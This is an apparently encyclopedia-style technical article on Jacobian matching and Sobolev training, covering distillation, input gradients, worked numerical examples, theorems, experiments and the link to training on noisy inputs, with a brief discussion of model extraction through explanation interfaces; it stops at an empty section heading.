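# Jacobian and gradient matching: copying a neural network from its derivatives as well as its outputs

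## What a network's input gradients say about its function

Jacobian matching, which some papers call gradient matching, trains one neural network (the student) to copy another (the teacher). Ordinary copying feeds the same inputs to both networks and adjusts the student until its outputs come close to the teacher's. Jacobian matching also trains the student to match the teacher's derivatives, which measure how the teacher's outputs would change if the input changed a little. Researchers proposed it mainly to compress large models and to train networks on less data. But a service that explains its predictions might return these derivatives to users, who could then train on them to copy the closed model behind the service.

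### Teachers, students and logits

A neural network is a function that takes a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a list of k numbers, such as one score for each class the image might belong to. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which function it is. The layers alternate between a linear operation and a non-linear one, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

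The k raw scores are called logits. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit zᵢ and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the probabilities determine the logits only up to an additive constant.

Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation, after *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). Hinton and colleagues argued that a network's knowledge is better thought of as its mapping from inputs to outputs than as the values of its weights, where people had been looking for it. A mapping can be copied between networks with different architectures, and it contains more than the right answers. A good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a much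 smaller one of being a carrot, and the ratios between such probabilities carry information about how the classifier generalises. To make these small probabilities count in training, they divided all the logits by a "temperature" above 1 before the softmax, which flattens the distribution.

A small network can learn much of a larger network's function from its outputs alone, so any benefit from adding derivatives should be measured against output matching. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network of Hinton and colleagues made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained in the normal way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training set. After they corrected a single bias term, it still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly.

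### The input gradient and the Jacobian

A partial derivative measures how fast one output of the network, such as the logit for "cat", changes as one input coordinate, such as a pixel's brightness, increases. The input gradient of that output is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to all d input coordinates. Together with f(x), it approximates the output at nearby inputs: f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·Δ, where Δ is a small change to the input.

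A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) point out in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* that the first-order Taylor formula is therefore exact for such a network as long as x and x + Δ lie on the same piece. The output and gradient at one point thus determine the output everywhere on that piece, but not where the piece ends.

A classifier with k outputs has k input gradients. Together they form the Jacobian, a table with k rows and d columns. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues set out to copy a classifier with 193 million weights for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 input numbers. For one photograph, the classifier outputs 1,000 logits, and the input gradient of each logit has 150,528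 entries. The full Jacobian therefore has about 150.5 million entries, more than three quarters of the number of weights in the model.

In practice people seldom compute the full Jacobian. They choose k weights u₁, …, u_k and take the input gradient of the weighted sum Σ uᵢfᵢ(x). This gradient is a vector-Jacobian product, the row vector u times the Jacobian, and has d entries. Setting one uᵢ to 1 and the rest to 0 gives row i of the Jacobian. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for derivatives in neural networks, computes such a product in one forward and one backward pass without building the Jacobian. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the typical computation at two to three times that of running the network, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure. The full Jacobian takes one product per output,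 as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows, which means 1,000 products for the ImageNet classifier.

How much a copier can learn from an input gradient depends on which scalar was differentiated. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The input gradient of this loss is also a vector-Jacobian product, with weights uᵢ = qᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. When the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, these weights are all close to zero and the loss gradient nearly vanishes, even where the Jacobian of the logits is large. A copier could therefore learn much more from one interface that returns "the gradient" than from another.

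### A worked example with three points

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, illustrate the use of derivatives with a drawing of a bent line and three sample points. The same idea works with numbers. Let the teacher be a function of one variable on the interval from 0 to 6, made of three straight pieces:

- f(x) = 2x from 0 to 2
- f(x) = 6 − x from 2 to 4
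- f(x) = 2x − 6 from 4 to 6

The function climbs to 4, drops to 2 and climbs again to 6. Its values at x = 1, 3 and 5 are 2, 3 and 4, which lie on the straight line g(x) = 1.5 + 0.5x. A student that learned g would fit the training data perfectly but miss both bends.

| x | Teacher's value | Teacher's slope | Line's value | Line's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sampled) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | undefined (bend) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
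| 3 (sampled) | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | undefined (bend) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 (sampled) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The straight line is one of infinitely many functions through the three points, so the values alone can't single out the teacher. But the straight line's slope is off by 1.5 at every sample, so it no longer fits once the loss also counts slope errors, which is the idea behind Sobolev training. The correct function then follows by school algebra. The line through (1, 2) with slope 2 is y = 2x, the line through (3, 3) with slope −1 is y = 6 − x, and the line through (5, 4) with slope 2 is y = 2x − 6. Neighbouring lines cross at x = 2 and x = 4, where the teacher bends.

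This works only if the student knows that the function is continuous and has at most three pieces. With a fourth or fifth piece, a function could match every value and slope at the samples and still differ from the original between them. The proof that Czarnecki and colleagues give for the general case makes a stronger assumption, that the borders between the pieces are known in advance. With d inputs, a learner then needs one value and one gradient per piece, compared with d + 1 values per piece without gradients. Czarnecki and colleagues note that this count does not carry over directly to real networks, where the pieces share parameters and their borders move during training.

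One value plus one gradient gives d + 1 numbers, the same as d + 1 values. In this idealised case, the gradient reduces the number of queries (or training examples) needed, because each answer contains more numbers, but it does not reduce the amount of information the learner has to collect.

### Weight gradients and hidden activations

In machine learning, "gradient" usually means the derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights, which an optimiser uses to improve a network. This weight gradient has one entry per weight and is computed for a given input and label, whereas an input gradient has one entry per input coordinate and is computed for given weights.

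"Gradient matching" adds to the confusion because it is also the standard name for a method of dataset condensation (or dataset distillation). *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) describes the goal as a small synthetic training set that has the same effect on training as the full one. The method adjusts the synthetic examples until the weight gradients they produce resemble those from real data, and it does not try to match a teacher's function.

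In federated learning, several parties train one model together by sharing their weight gradients but not their data. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) gives an algorithm that recovers private training examples from those shared gradients. The participants already have the model, and the gradients leak data, whereas someone who queries a closed model for input gradients chose the input and learns about the model.

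Hidden activations are the intermediate values, rather than derivatives, that a network computes between input and output. Some distillation methods match them along with the outputs, but hidden activations, unlike the Jacobian, depend on the network's internal layout.

Two networks can compute the same function, and so have the same input gradients, but have different activations and weight gradients. Suppose a network has one input and one hidden neuron, which multiplies the input by 3 and applies a ReLU, and the output is 2 times the result. At x = 1, the activation is 3, and the output and input gradient are both 6. If we double the incoming weight to 6 and halve the outgoing weight to 1, the output and input gradient are still 6, but the activation doubles and the derivative of the output with respect to the incoming weight falls from 2 to 1. Similarly, reordering the hidden neurons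 in a larger network reorders the activations and weight gradients but doesn't change the Jacobian, since the network still computes the same function.

Srinivas and Fleuret give this as one of two reasons for using the Jacobian to transfer knowledge between architectures. The other is that the Jacobian's size depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. A student with ten layers and a teacher with a hundred have Jacobians of the same shape, so a loss can compare them entry by entry. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the outputs also have both properties.

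### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two measures of a copy's success. Task accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the teacher's answer, right or wrong. If a teacher is right on 90 of 100 test images, a perfect replica has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity, while a student that got every image right would have 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. The extreme case of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy and the teacher agree on every possible input.

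Whether accuracy or fidelity matters depends on the copy's purpose. A free substitute for a paid service needs to be accurate, while a copy used to rehearse an attack, for instance by searching it for inputs that will also fool the teacher, needs fidelity. The teacher's derivatives are evidence about the teacher, including its mistakes, so they bear directly on fidelity but help accuracy only to the extent that the teacher is right.

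A fidelity figure also means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of small clothing images by training a new model on the classifier's labels. Even when the copy had the same starting weights and order of training batches as the original, the two agreed on only 93.7% of ordinary test images and 65.7% of random noise inputs. More than one function fit the training labels, much as more than one fit the three values above, and those functions could differ most far from the data.

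### What an interface may return

How much a copier can learn from each query depends first on what the model's owner returns. Jagielski and colleagues list the usual options, from a label alone up to the logits. Input gradients and the weights can be added to this list. The sizes below are for their ImageNet classifier.

| Returned | Numbers per answer |
|---|---|
| Top label | 1 |
| Top label and its probability | 2 |
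| Top five labels and their probabilities | 10 |
| All class probabilities | 1,000 |
| All logits | 1,000 |
| Input gradient of one output | 150,528 |
| Full Jacobian | 150,528,000 |
| The weights (released once) | 193 million |

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, note that the most basic saliency map, a picture of which parts of an input mattered for a prediction, is the input gradient. Showing users this map therefore gives them the gradient, which for a linear model is the weight vector itself. Security researchers usually call a model "black-box" if outsiders can only query it and "white-box" if they can inspect its parameters. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations, object to both labels for an interface that returns gradients, because "black-box" understates what the user receives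 and "white-box" wrongly implies access to the weights.

The increase from 1,000 numbers to 150,528 is a poor guide to how much more a copy can learn. When Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy on a tenth of the ImageNet photographs, its top-five fidelity was 84.18% using the teacher's full list of 1,000 probabilities and 84.52% using only the top five, so the other 995 gave no detectable benefit.

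Anyone who knew a network's outputs at every input could work out its derivatives, so the Jacobian contains no information that the full set of outputs lacks. Any advantage it offers must come from the student seeing only a limited number of inputs. Oksuz and colleagues propose measuring what an extra signal adds fairly, by giving the same attacker the same background knowledge and number of queries, with and without the signal, and taking the difference in the result. They also warn that many published studies change the training method or the choice of queries at the same time, which makes the signal's effect hard to isolate.

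## Sobolev training: fitting values and derivatives together

Researchers were training networks on derivatives by the early 1990s. In 1991 Kurt Hornik proved that a network with one hidden layer of smooth, bounded units can approximate a function and its derivatives together, to any accuracy, if the layer is wide enough. In the same year Patrice Simard and colleagues introduced tangent prop, which trains a classifier to have zero slope along directions that shouldn't affect the classification, such as a slight rotation of a handwritten digit. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun's double backpropagation (1992) penalised the input gradient of the training loss, so that small changes to an input would affect the loss less. Both methods push slopes towards zero, on the assumption that the right function is flat there, rather than copying the slopes of another function.

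Czarnecki and colleagues replaced the zero with the target function's derivative. They called the method Sobolev training, after Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* that an older name is Hermite learning.

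### The loss and its cheap version

Let f be the teacher, m the student and x₁, …, x_N the training inputs. Ordinary distillation minimises the sum of ℓ(m(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)), where ℓ is some measure of error, such as the squared difference. Sobolev training adds a second error, ℓ₁, for the Jacobians D:

Σᵢ [ ℓ(m(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)) + α ℓ₁(Dm(xᵢ), Df(xᵢ)) ]

The general form also has terms for second and higher derivatives. These are useless for a ReLU network, because the second derivative of a piecewise linear function is zero wherever it exists.

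The weight α sets how much the slopes count. It has no natural value, because slopes depend on the units of the input. Changing the scale of pixel brightness from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every slope by 255 and every squared slope error by 65,025, although the function is the same. *Inverse-Dirichlet Weighting Enables Reliable Training of Physics Informed Neural Networks* (2021) therefore treats Sobolev training as a problem with several objectives, which the weights combine into one.

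Computing the full Jacobian of a teacher with k outputs takes k backward passes. Czarnecki and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random unit vector v and matching only the projections of the teacher's and student's Jacobians onto v. In their experiments with game-playing networks, v has one entry per output, so each projection is a single vector-Jacobian product.

With a squared error, this shortcut is correct on average, up to a constant factor. If v is uniform on the unit sphere in k dimensions, the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix divided by k. The average of ‖vᵀA‖² is therefore ‖A‖²/k, where A is the difference between the two Jacobians and ‖A‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Each draw of v gives a noisy estimate of the full mismatch, divided by k. The game-playing experiments use the norm instead of its square, so the equality doesn't hold there, but the average is still zero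 only if the Jacobians agree.

We could also draw v in the input space and match how fast the outputs change along that random direction, but this signal is much weaker in high dimension. A random unit vector in d dimensions has an average squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction, so for a photograph of 150,528 numbers, the squared projection of a gradient is on average 150,528 times smaller than the gradient's squared length. Fisher and colleagues simulated such projections with up to 2,000 input dimensions, and their student's error approached that of a student trained without gradients. They therefore use vectors of length about √d, which for a squared loss is the same as multiplying α by d. Projecting on the outputs weakens the signal much less for the game-playing networks, because they have only three to six outputs.

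### One training step and what it costs

Multiplying by weight matrices takes up most of a network's running time, so we can measure the compute for a step by counting these multiplications per layer. With one projection vector v, the step runs as follows.

1. The teacher's forward pass computes f(x), at one multiplication per layer.
2. The teacher's backward pass computes the input gradient of v·f(x), at one more. The teacher's activations have to stay in memory until this pass is over.
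3. The student's forward pass computes m(x) and stores the activations, at one multiplication per layer.
4. The student's backward pass computes the input gradient of v·m(x), at one more. The software also has to store the intermediate results of this pass, because the next step differentiates through them.
5. The software computes the loss and differentiates it with respect to the student's weights. The value error leads back through the forward pass, and the slope error leads back through the backward pass of step 4. This is the double backpropagation. Each route takes two multiplications per layer, one for the gradient of the layer's weights and one to carry the calculation on to the next layer, which makes four.
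6. The optimiser updates the student's weights and leaves the teacher alone.

A Sobolev step with one projection takes six multiplications per student layer, compared with three for ordinary distillation (one forward and two backward). The teacher needs two per layer instead of one. The step therefore takes roughly twice as long as an ordinary one. The memory for the student's intermediate results also roughly doubles, but the memory for its weights stays the same. Matching the full Jacobian of a classifier with 1,000 classes would repeat the derivative work 1,000 times, for about 3,000 multiplications per student layer.

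If the training inputs are fixed, the teacher can run once on each and its outputs and derivatives can be saved to disk. At four bytes per number, the input gradient for a photograph of 150,528 numbers takes about 600 kilobytes. A million photographs would need about 600 gigabytes for one gradient each, against 4 gigabytes for all their logits. When someone copies a model behind an interface, steps 1 and 2 run on the owner's machines, so the copier pays for the queries and the student's computation. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that distillation on noisy inputs has a similar effect to matching derivatives, to first order, and it avoids double backpropagation.

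To see what the slope error contributes in step 5, take the three-piece teacher from the earlier example at x = 1, where its value and slope are both 2. Let the student be a single neuron, m(x) = a·ReLU(wx + b), with a = w = 1 and b = 0. At x = 1 its value is 1 and its slope, aw, is 1. With squared errors and α = 1, the loss is 1 + 1 = 2, and its derivatives are:

| Student's weight | From the value error | From the slope error |
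|---|---|---|
| a | −2 | −2 |
| w | −2 | −2 |
| b | −2 | 0 |

One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 gives a = w = 1.4 and b = 0.2. The student's value at x = 1 is then 2.24 and its slope is 1.96. If the loss included only the value error, the same step would give a value of 1.68 and a slope of 1.44.

The zero in the last row is typical of ReLU networks. A small change to a bias moves a bend, but the slope at a training input stays the same unless the bend passes over that input. If the input lies on the wrong side of one of the student's bends, the slope error may be large and still have zero gradient with respect to the bias, so only the value error contributes to the bias's gradient.

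The jump in the ReLU's slope from 0 to 1 also complicates proofs. *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-Input Neural Operator Learning in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) bounds the test error of Sobolev-trained neural operators, which are networks that take whole functions as inputs. The usual proof assumes that the activation's derivative changes gradually, so the paper has to use a different one.

### What the theorems establish

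Hornik's theorem applies to networks with smooth units, but most modern networks use ReLUs. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that for any function with a continuous derivative on a closed, bounded region, some ReLU network with one hidden layer approximates both the function and its first derivatives to any chosen accuracy. By Hornik's theorem, a sum of smooth units can approximate the function and its first derivatives. The proof replaces the curve of each smooth unit with a chain of short straight chords, which a sum of ReLUs can reproduce. By the mean value theorem, each chord has the same slope as the curve at some point between the chord's ends. The curve's slope hardly changes over such a short stretch, so the chord is close to the curve in both height and slope.

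This theorem sets no limit on the number of units the network may need, and it doesn't show whether training would find the right weights. It also applies only when the target slopes are the derivatives of the target function. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if g is a continuous function that differs from the derivative of f, differentiable functions cannot approximate both the values of f and the slopes given by g arbitrarily closely everywhere.

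Czarnecki and colleagues show, though, that for any finite set of inputs, with any values and slopes assigned to them, some ReLU network fits them all exactly. In one dimension, their construction puts a short segment with the right value and slope at each training point, adds a steep ramp down to zero on either side, and leaves the function at zero everywhere else.

We can apply this to the three-piece teacher and its samples at 1, 3 and 5. With segments 0.2 wide and ramps 0.1 wide, the function matches the teacher's value and slope exactly at all three points, so its Sobolev loss is zero. But at x = 2 its value is 0, while the teacher's is 4. Zero training loss therefore does not show that the student has copied the teacher, so the student has to be tested on fresh inputs.

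Cocola and Hand (2020), in *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that training can reach such a fit for two-layer ReLU networks with far more weights than data. They showed that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, can fit arbitrary values and directional derivatives from a random start, provided that the training inputs are far enough apart.

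The claim that derivatives save data rests on a different argument. Suppose the learner knows that the target belongs to some family of functions. Czarnecki and colleagues define K_reg as the smallest number such that any function in the family matching the target's values at K_reg distinct points, however chosen, must be the target. K_sob is the same number when the derivatives must match too. They show that K_sob ≤ K_reg, which follows from the definitions because a learner can always ignore the derivatives. Derivatives therefore never increase the number of points needed, but how much they reduce it depends on the family.

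The simplest example is a polynomial of degree n, which has n + 1 coefficients, so its values at n + 1 points determine it. Czarnecki and colleagues write that ⌈n/2⌉ points (n/2 rounded up) are enough if the slopes are also known. This is one too few whenever n is even. For n = 2, the formula gives a single point, where the value and slope provide only two equations for three coefficients. For example, x² and 5x² both have value 0 and slope 0 at x = 0.

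The correct number of points is ⌈(n + 1)/2⌉. If two polynomials of degree at most n agree in value and slope at k points, their difference has a double root at each point. A polynomial with k double roots is either zero everywhere or of degree at least 2k, so the difference must be zero once 2k is greater than n. Quadratics and cubics therefore both need two points when slopes are given, while from values alone a quadratic needs three and a cubic needs four. Slopes cut the number of points by about half but, as with the piecewise linear functions, they don't reduce the total number of values and slopes needed.

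In the family of normal distribution curves, slopes can save more than that. A curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 has the same height at x = 0 and at x = 3 as a curve with mean of about 2.847 and standard deviation of about 1.641, so two values are not always enough to identify the curve. One value and one slope at a single point are always enough. At x = 0 the first curve has a height of about 0.054 and a slope of twice that. Czarnecki and colleagues' derivation reduces these two numbers to the equation −ln s − 4s = −4, where s is the variance. The left side falls steadily as s grows, so s = 1 is the only solution, and the mean is 0 + 2s = 2.

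These counts assume that the answers are exact and that the learner knows the family and can solve for the right member. A student network in training has neither advantage, so its error has to be measured experimentally.

### Test functions and Atari policies

Czarnecki and colleagues first trained networks on seven functions of two variables that engineers use to benchmark optimisation methods. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs and learned from 20, 100 or 10,000 random points, using either values alone or values and gradients with equal weight. They then measured the mean squared error on 10,000 other points. Adding gradients reduced the error significantly on six of the seven functions, by what they describe as orders of magnitude. The gain was largest with few points but persisted with 10,000.

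Both students trained on 20 points, but the Sobolev student received 60 numbers (a value and a two-component gradient at each point) and the ordinary student received 20. This is the right comparison if obtaining the gradient along with each value takes no extra work. It doesn't show whether a gradient helps more than values at two additional points would.

The exception was Ackley's function, which Czarnecki and colleagues included to expose a weakness of Sobolev training. It is a broad bowl with ripples on it, one per unit in each direction. The square they used, from −5 to 5 on each axis, therefore has about 100 dimples, and 20 training points leave at least 80 of them without a sample. The function's formula gives the ripples slopes of up to about 5.8 along each axis, while the bowl's own slope never exceeds 2.9. The gradient at a random point therefore mostly reflects which side of a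 ripple the point is on, and a student that extends this slope to the surrounding area gets the values there wrong. With enough points to cover the ripples, Sobolev training was better on Ackley's function too.

The second experiment distilled agents that had learned to play three Atari games, Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, by reinforcement learning. Each agent's policy network takes four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels and returns a probability for each of three, four or six actions, depending on the game. Czarnecki and colleagues recorded 100,000 game states per agent, trained a smaller student network on various fractions of them, and tested it on the rest, which came from different episodes. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, plus a term for matching the gradients of the log-probabilities projected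 onto random vectors.

In every setting, the Sobolev student was closer to the teacher, with lower divergence and more frequent agreement on the preferred action. The gain was again largest with the least data. It was small on Pong, which Czarnecki and colleagues explain by noting that the teacher gives all actions equal probability most of the time, because the choice of action doesn't matter until the ball comes near the paddle. They plot these results but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to say exactly how many fewer states the Sobolev student needs.

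Both measures assess the student's fidelity to the teacher's choices, not the student's score in the game. A projected gradient is also much larger than the policy's output, with 28,224 entries compared with at most six probabilities.

Czarnecki and colleagues also tried Sobolev training on synthetic gradients. In this technique, a small module predicts the gradient that backpropagation would deliver to part of a larger network, so the parts can train without waiting for each other. On ImageNet, with the network split into four parts, top-five accuracy was 86.9% without gradient supervision of the modules and 87.4% with it. Ordinary backpropagation reached 92.3%.

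### Speed and stability of training

Adding derivatives to the loss could make it easier or harder to minimise, even where the extra data would help. To see why, suppose the student's remaining error is a ripple, A sin(ωx). Its average squared value is A²/2 and its average squared slope is A²ω²/2. With α = 1, the slope term multiplies the ripple's weight in the loss by 1 + ω², so fine ripples gain far more weight than broad ones.

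Networks tend to learn broad shapes well before fine detail. In a simplified model where each ripple decays independently, ordinary training might remove a ripple with ω = 1 a hundred times as fast as one with ω = 10. The slope term multiplies these speeds by 2 and 101, which cuts the ratio to about 2, so the fine detail no longer delays training as much. But if ordinary training removed both ripples equally fast, the slope term would make the fine ripple decay about 50 times as fast as the broad one. Training would then be unstable for the fine detail unless the step size were small, and a small step size would make the broad shapes slow to learn.

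Most of the theory so far favors Sobolev training. *Sobolev Acceleration and Statistical Optimality for Learning Elliptic Equations via Gradient Descent* (2022) reports faster convergence for both a kernel method and a small neural network on a sum of sine waves in ten dimensions, with 1,000 data points. The objective contains the student's derivatives but doesn't need the target's gradients as data, so the speedup came from the form of the loss rather than from extra information about the target. *Sobolev Training for Operator Learning* (2024) tracks the distance between the learner's and target's weight vectors during training and derives faster convergence when the loss includes a derivative term. In their literature review, Fisher and colleagues credit Oh and colleagues with a proof that Sobolev training improves the conditioning of the loss for certain two-layer ReLU networks, meaning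 that the curvature of the loss surface varies less between directions.

Faster convergence on the training data doesn't rule out worse predictions on new data, and Fisher and colleagues found settings where training on gradients made those predictions worse. They studied a random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the p output weights. The teacher applies a fixed curve to one weighted sum of the inputs. The student receives n values and, with each value, the derivatives along k random input directions. They calculated the test error in the limit where p, n and the input dimension d all grow in proportion. Parts of the calculation use non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with it closely.

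When a student is trained on values alone, its error peaks when the number of weights p is close to the number of examples n, because it then has just enough weights to fit the data exactly and none to spare for making the fit smooth. Fisher and colleagues found that adding k directional derivatives per example moves the peak to p = (k + 1)n, as if each derivative were one more data point. With 1,000 examples and k = 1, the peak moves from 1,000 weights to 2,000, so the gradients help a great deal near 1,000 weights but hurt near 2,000.

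Training on gradients helped mainly when models had few weights for the amount of data. In the main example, when models had many more weights than data, it slightly improved predictions of new gradients but made predictions of values worse. In another example, with a different teacher and many samples per input dimension, it made even the gradient predictions worse.

Fisher and colleagues then counted each directional derivative as one function evaluation. With the total fixed, the large models predicted values best when trained on values alone. This count is reasonable if each derivative comes from a separate evaluation of the function at a nearby point. It is much too high for backpropagation, which computes the derivatives in all d directions with only as much computation as a few evaluations.

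These results don't carry over directly to the deep students of Czarnecki and colleagues. In the limit that Fisher and colleagues study, a random-feature model can learn only the linear part of the teacher, and its fixed hidden layer can't adapt to the gradient directions. Fisher and colleagues suggest two further reasons why others have seen gains in large networks: the test functions of Czarnecki and colleagues have only two inputs, and many scientific applications have few samples compared with the input dimension. Still, the random-feature model is a counterexample to the idea that a learner can only gain from true derivatives. The inequality K_sob ≤ K_reg applies to a learner that may ignore the slopes, but a student with a slope term in its loss has to take them into account.

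### When there is no best student

Among students of a given size, there may be none with the lowest loss for training to find. This can happen if the set of functions that such students compute isn't closed, which means that a sequence of them can converge to a function that no student of that size computes. The loss then falls towards a limit that it never reaches.

The standard example uses two nearly identical neurons. For a smooth activation σ, the difference n[σ(x + 1/n) − σ(x)] approaches the derivative σ′(x) as n grows. Two neurons can compute this difference for any n, but their output weights are n and −n, so the weights must grow as the approximation improves. Usually no network of the same size computes σ′ exactly.

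Some mathematicians had speculated that in Sobolev spaces, where convergence is more demanding, networks of a fixed size couldn't get arbitrarily close to a target that none of them can equal. Mahan, King and Cloninger (2020) showed in *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* that with smooth activations they often can. They also trained networks on such targets with a Sobolev loss. The error fell quickly and the weights grew slowly, so the derivative term didn't keep the weights bounded. Capping the weights in advance makes the set of networks closed, but the networks then can't get arbitrarily close to some targets.

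Their main theorem doesn't cover ReLUs, for which the same trick gives a different result. With ReLUs, the difference n[σ(x + 1/n) − σ(x)] is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 1/n. As n grows, the ramp approaches a step, and the error in values goes to zero. But the ramp's slope is n, so the integral of the squared slope is n² · (1/n) = n, which grows without limit. A Sobolev loss therefore prevents training from approaching the step in this way.

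Martinet and Bungert (2026) prove in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, some student attains the minimum of the Sobolev loss. This is not always true with two hidden layers. They construct a target for which students with four units in the first hidden layer and six in the second can make the Sobolev loss arbitrarily small but never zero, and their weights go to infinity as the loss approaches zero. The target is itself a larger ReLU network, as is usual in distillation.

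Martinet and Bungert conclude that deep students need a penalty on large weights, such as weight decay, for a best student to exist. They state their theorems for a loss averaged over a whole region of inputs and leave open whether a best student always exists for a finite list of training points.

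## Jacobian matching and its link to distillation on noisy inputs

Srinivas and Fleuret objected that earlier work on matching Jacobians gave no principle for choosing the slope error and didn't explain how the method relates to ordinary distillation. To address both points, they start from a simpler procedure, which adds a little random noise to each training input and trains the student to match the teacher's output on the same noisy input. They claim that this is equivalent to matching Jacobians. If so, a student can learn about the teacher's slopes from outputs alone, even when the teacher is a closed model.

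### The derivation

For a single output, let r(x) = T(x) − S(x) be the teacher's output minus the student's. The noise ξ has d independent Gaussian entries, each with mean 0 and variance σ². We want the average of r(x + ξ)² over the noise.

1. For small noise, replace r near x with its first-order approximation: r(x + ξ) ≈ r + ξ·∇r, where r and ∇r on the right are taken at x.
2. Squaring this gives r² + 2r(ξ·∇r) + (ξ·∇r)².
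3. Average over the noise. The first term contains no noise and stays as it is. The second averages to zero because the noise has mean zero.
4. The third term is a sum of products ξᵢξⱼ ∂ᵢr ∂ⱼr. When i and j differ, ξᵢ and ξⱼ are independent and their product averages to zero. When they are equal, ξᵢ² averages to σ². What remains is σ²‖∇r‖².

Since ∇r = ∇T − ∇S, adding up the k outputs gives

E[ Σᵢ (Tᵢ(x + ξ) − Sᵢ(x + ξ))² ] ≈ Σᵢ (Tᵢ(x) − Sᵢ(x))² + σ² Σᵢ ‖∇Tᵢ(x) − ∇Sᵢ(x)‖²

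The right side is the ordinary distillation loss plus the noise variance σ² times the squared difference between the Jacobians. This is the Sobolev loss with squared errors and σ² in place of the weight α. Srinivas and Fleuret give the remaining error as order σ⁴, and as exactly zero for piecewise linear networks.

The second term matches the student's slopes to the teacher's only because the teacher also runs on the noisy input. If the target stayed fixed while the input moved, ∇T would drop out and this term would push the student's slopes towards zero, as in double backpropagation.

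Srinivas and Fleuret also use the derivation to explain why Jacobian matching helps. Training on a finite number of noisy copies of an image gives only a rough estimate of the average over the noise, whereas the Jacobian term computes that average directly.

### The missing term

The first step of the derivation drops the curvature of r too early. The next term in the approximation is ½ξᵀHξ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of r. Squaring multiplies it by 2r, and the product r·ξᵀHξ averages to σ²rΔr, where Δr, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives along the d axes. The correct expansion for one output is therefore

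E[r(x + ξ)²] = r² + σ²‖∇r‖² + σ²rΔr + O(σ⁴)

The extra term is of the same order as the Jacobian term, so reducing the noise doesn't make it relatively less important. *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation* (2019) gives a general formula that leads to the same result. Small input noise changes any smooth loss by an average of σ²/2 times its Laplacian, and the Laplacian of r² is 2‖∇r‖² + 2rΔr.

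For example, suppose the teacher is x² and the student is the line 2x − 2. At x = 1, the teacher's value is 1 and the student's is 0, but both have slope 2. At the noisy input 1 + ξ, the difference r is 1 + ξ², and the average of its square is 1 + 2σ² + 3σ⁴. The Jacobian formula gives 1, because the slopes agree. The missing 2σ² is the term σ²rΔr, with r = 1 and Δr = 2.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analysed training with noisy inputs and fixed targets. He kept the second-derivative term, which he noted an earlier analysis had mishandled through an inconsistent Taylor expansion. He then argued that the term could be dropped when finding the best network, because it contains the difference between the network's output and the average target. At the minimum, that difference is of order σ², so the whole term is of order σ⁴.

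The same thing happens in the example if the line can move up. The average loss is lowest when the line's height at x = 1 is 1 + σ², which makes r = −σ² and the missing term only −2σ⁴.

Bishop assumes a network flexible enough to reach the best output at every input. In distillation, a student that flexible could copy the teacher exactly, with zero Jacobian error. The two losses would then share a minimum, but ordinary distillation with enough data would have the same minimum. A student much smaller than its teacher usually can't get r close to zero everywhere, so the missing term can change the solution.

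The argument also applies only at the end of training. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) examines the corresponding dropped term for noise added to a network's weights. That term had a significant effect in practice, and the regularisation it caused was harmful.

### Piecewise linear networks

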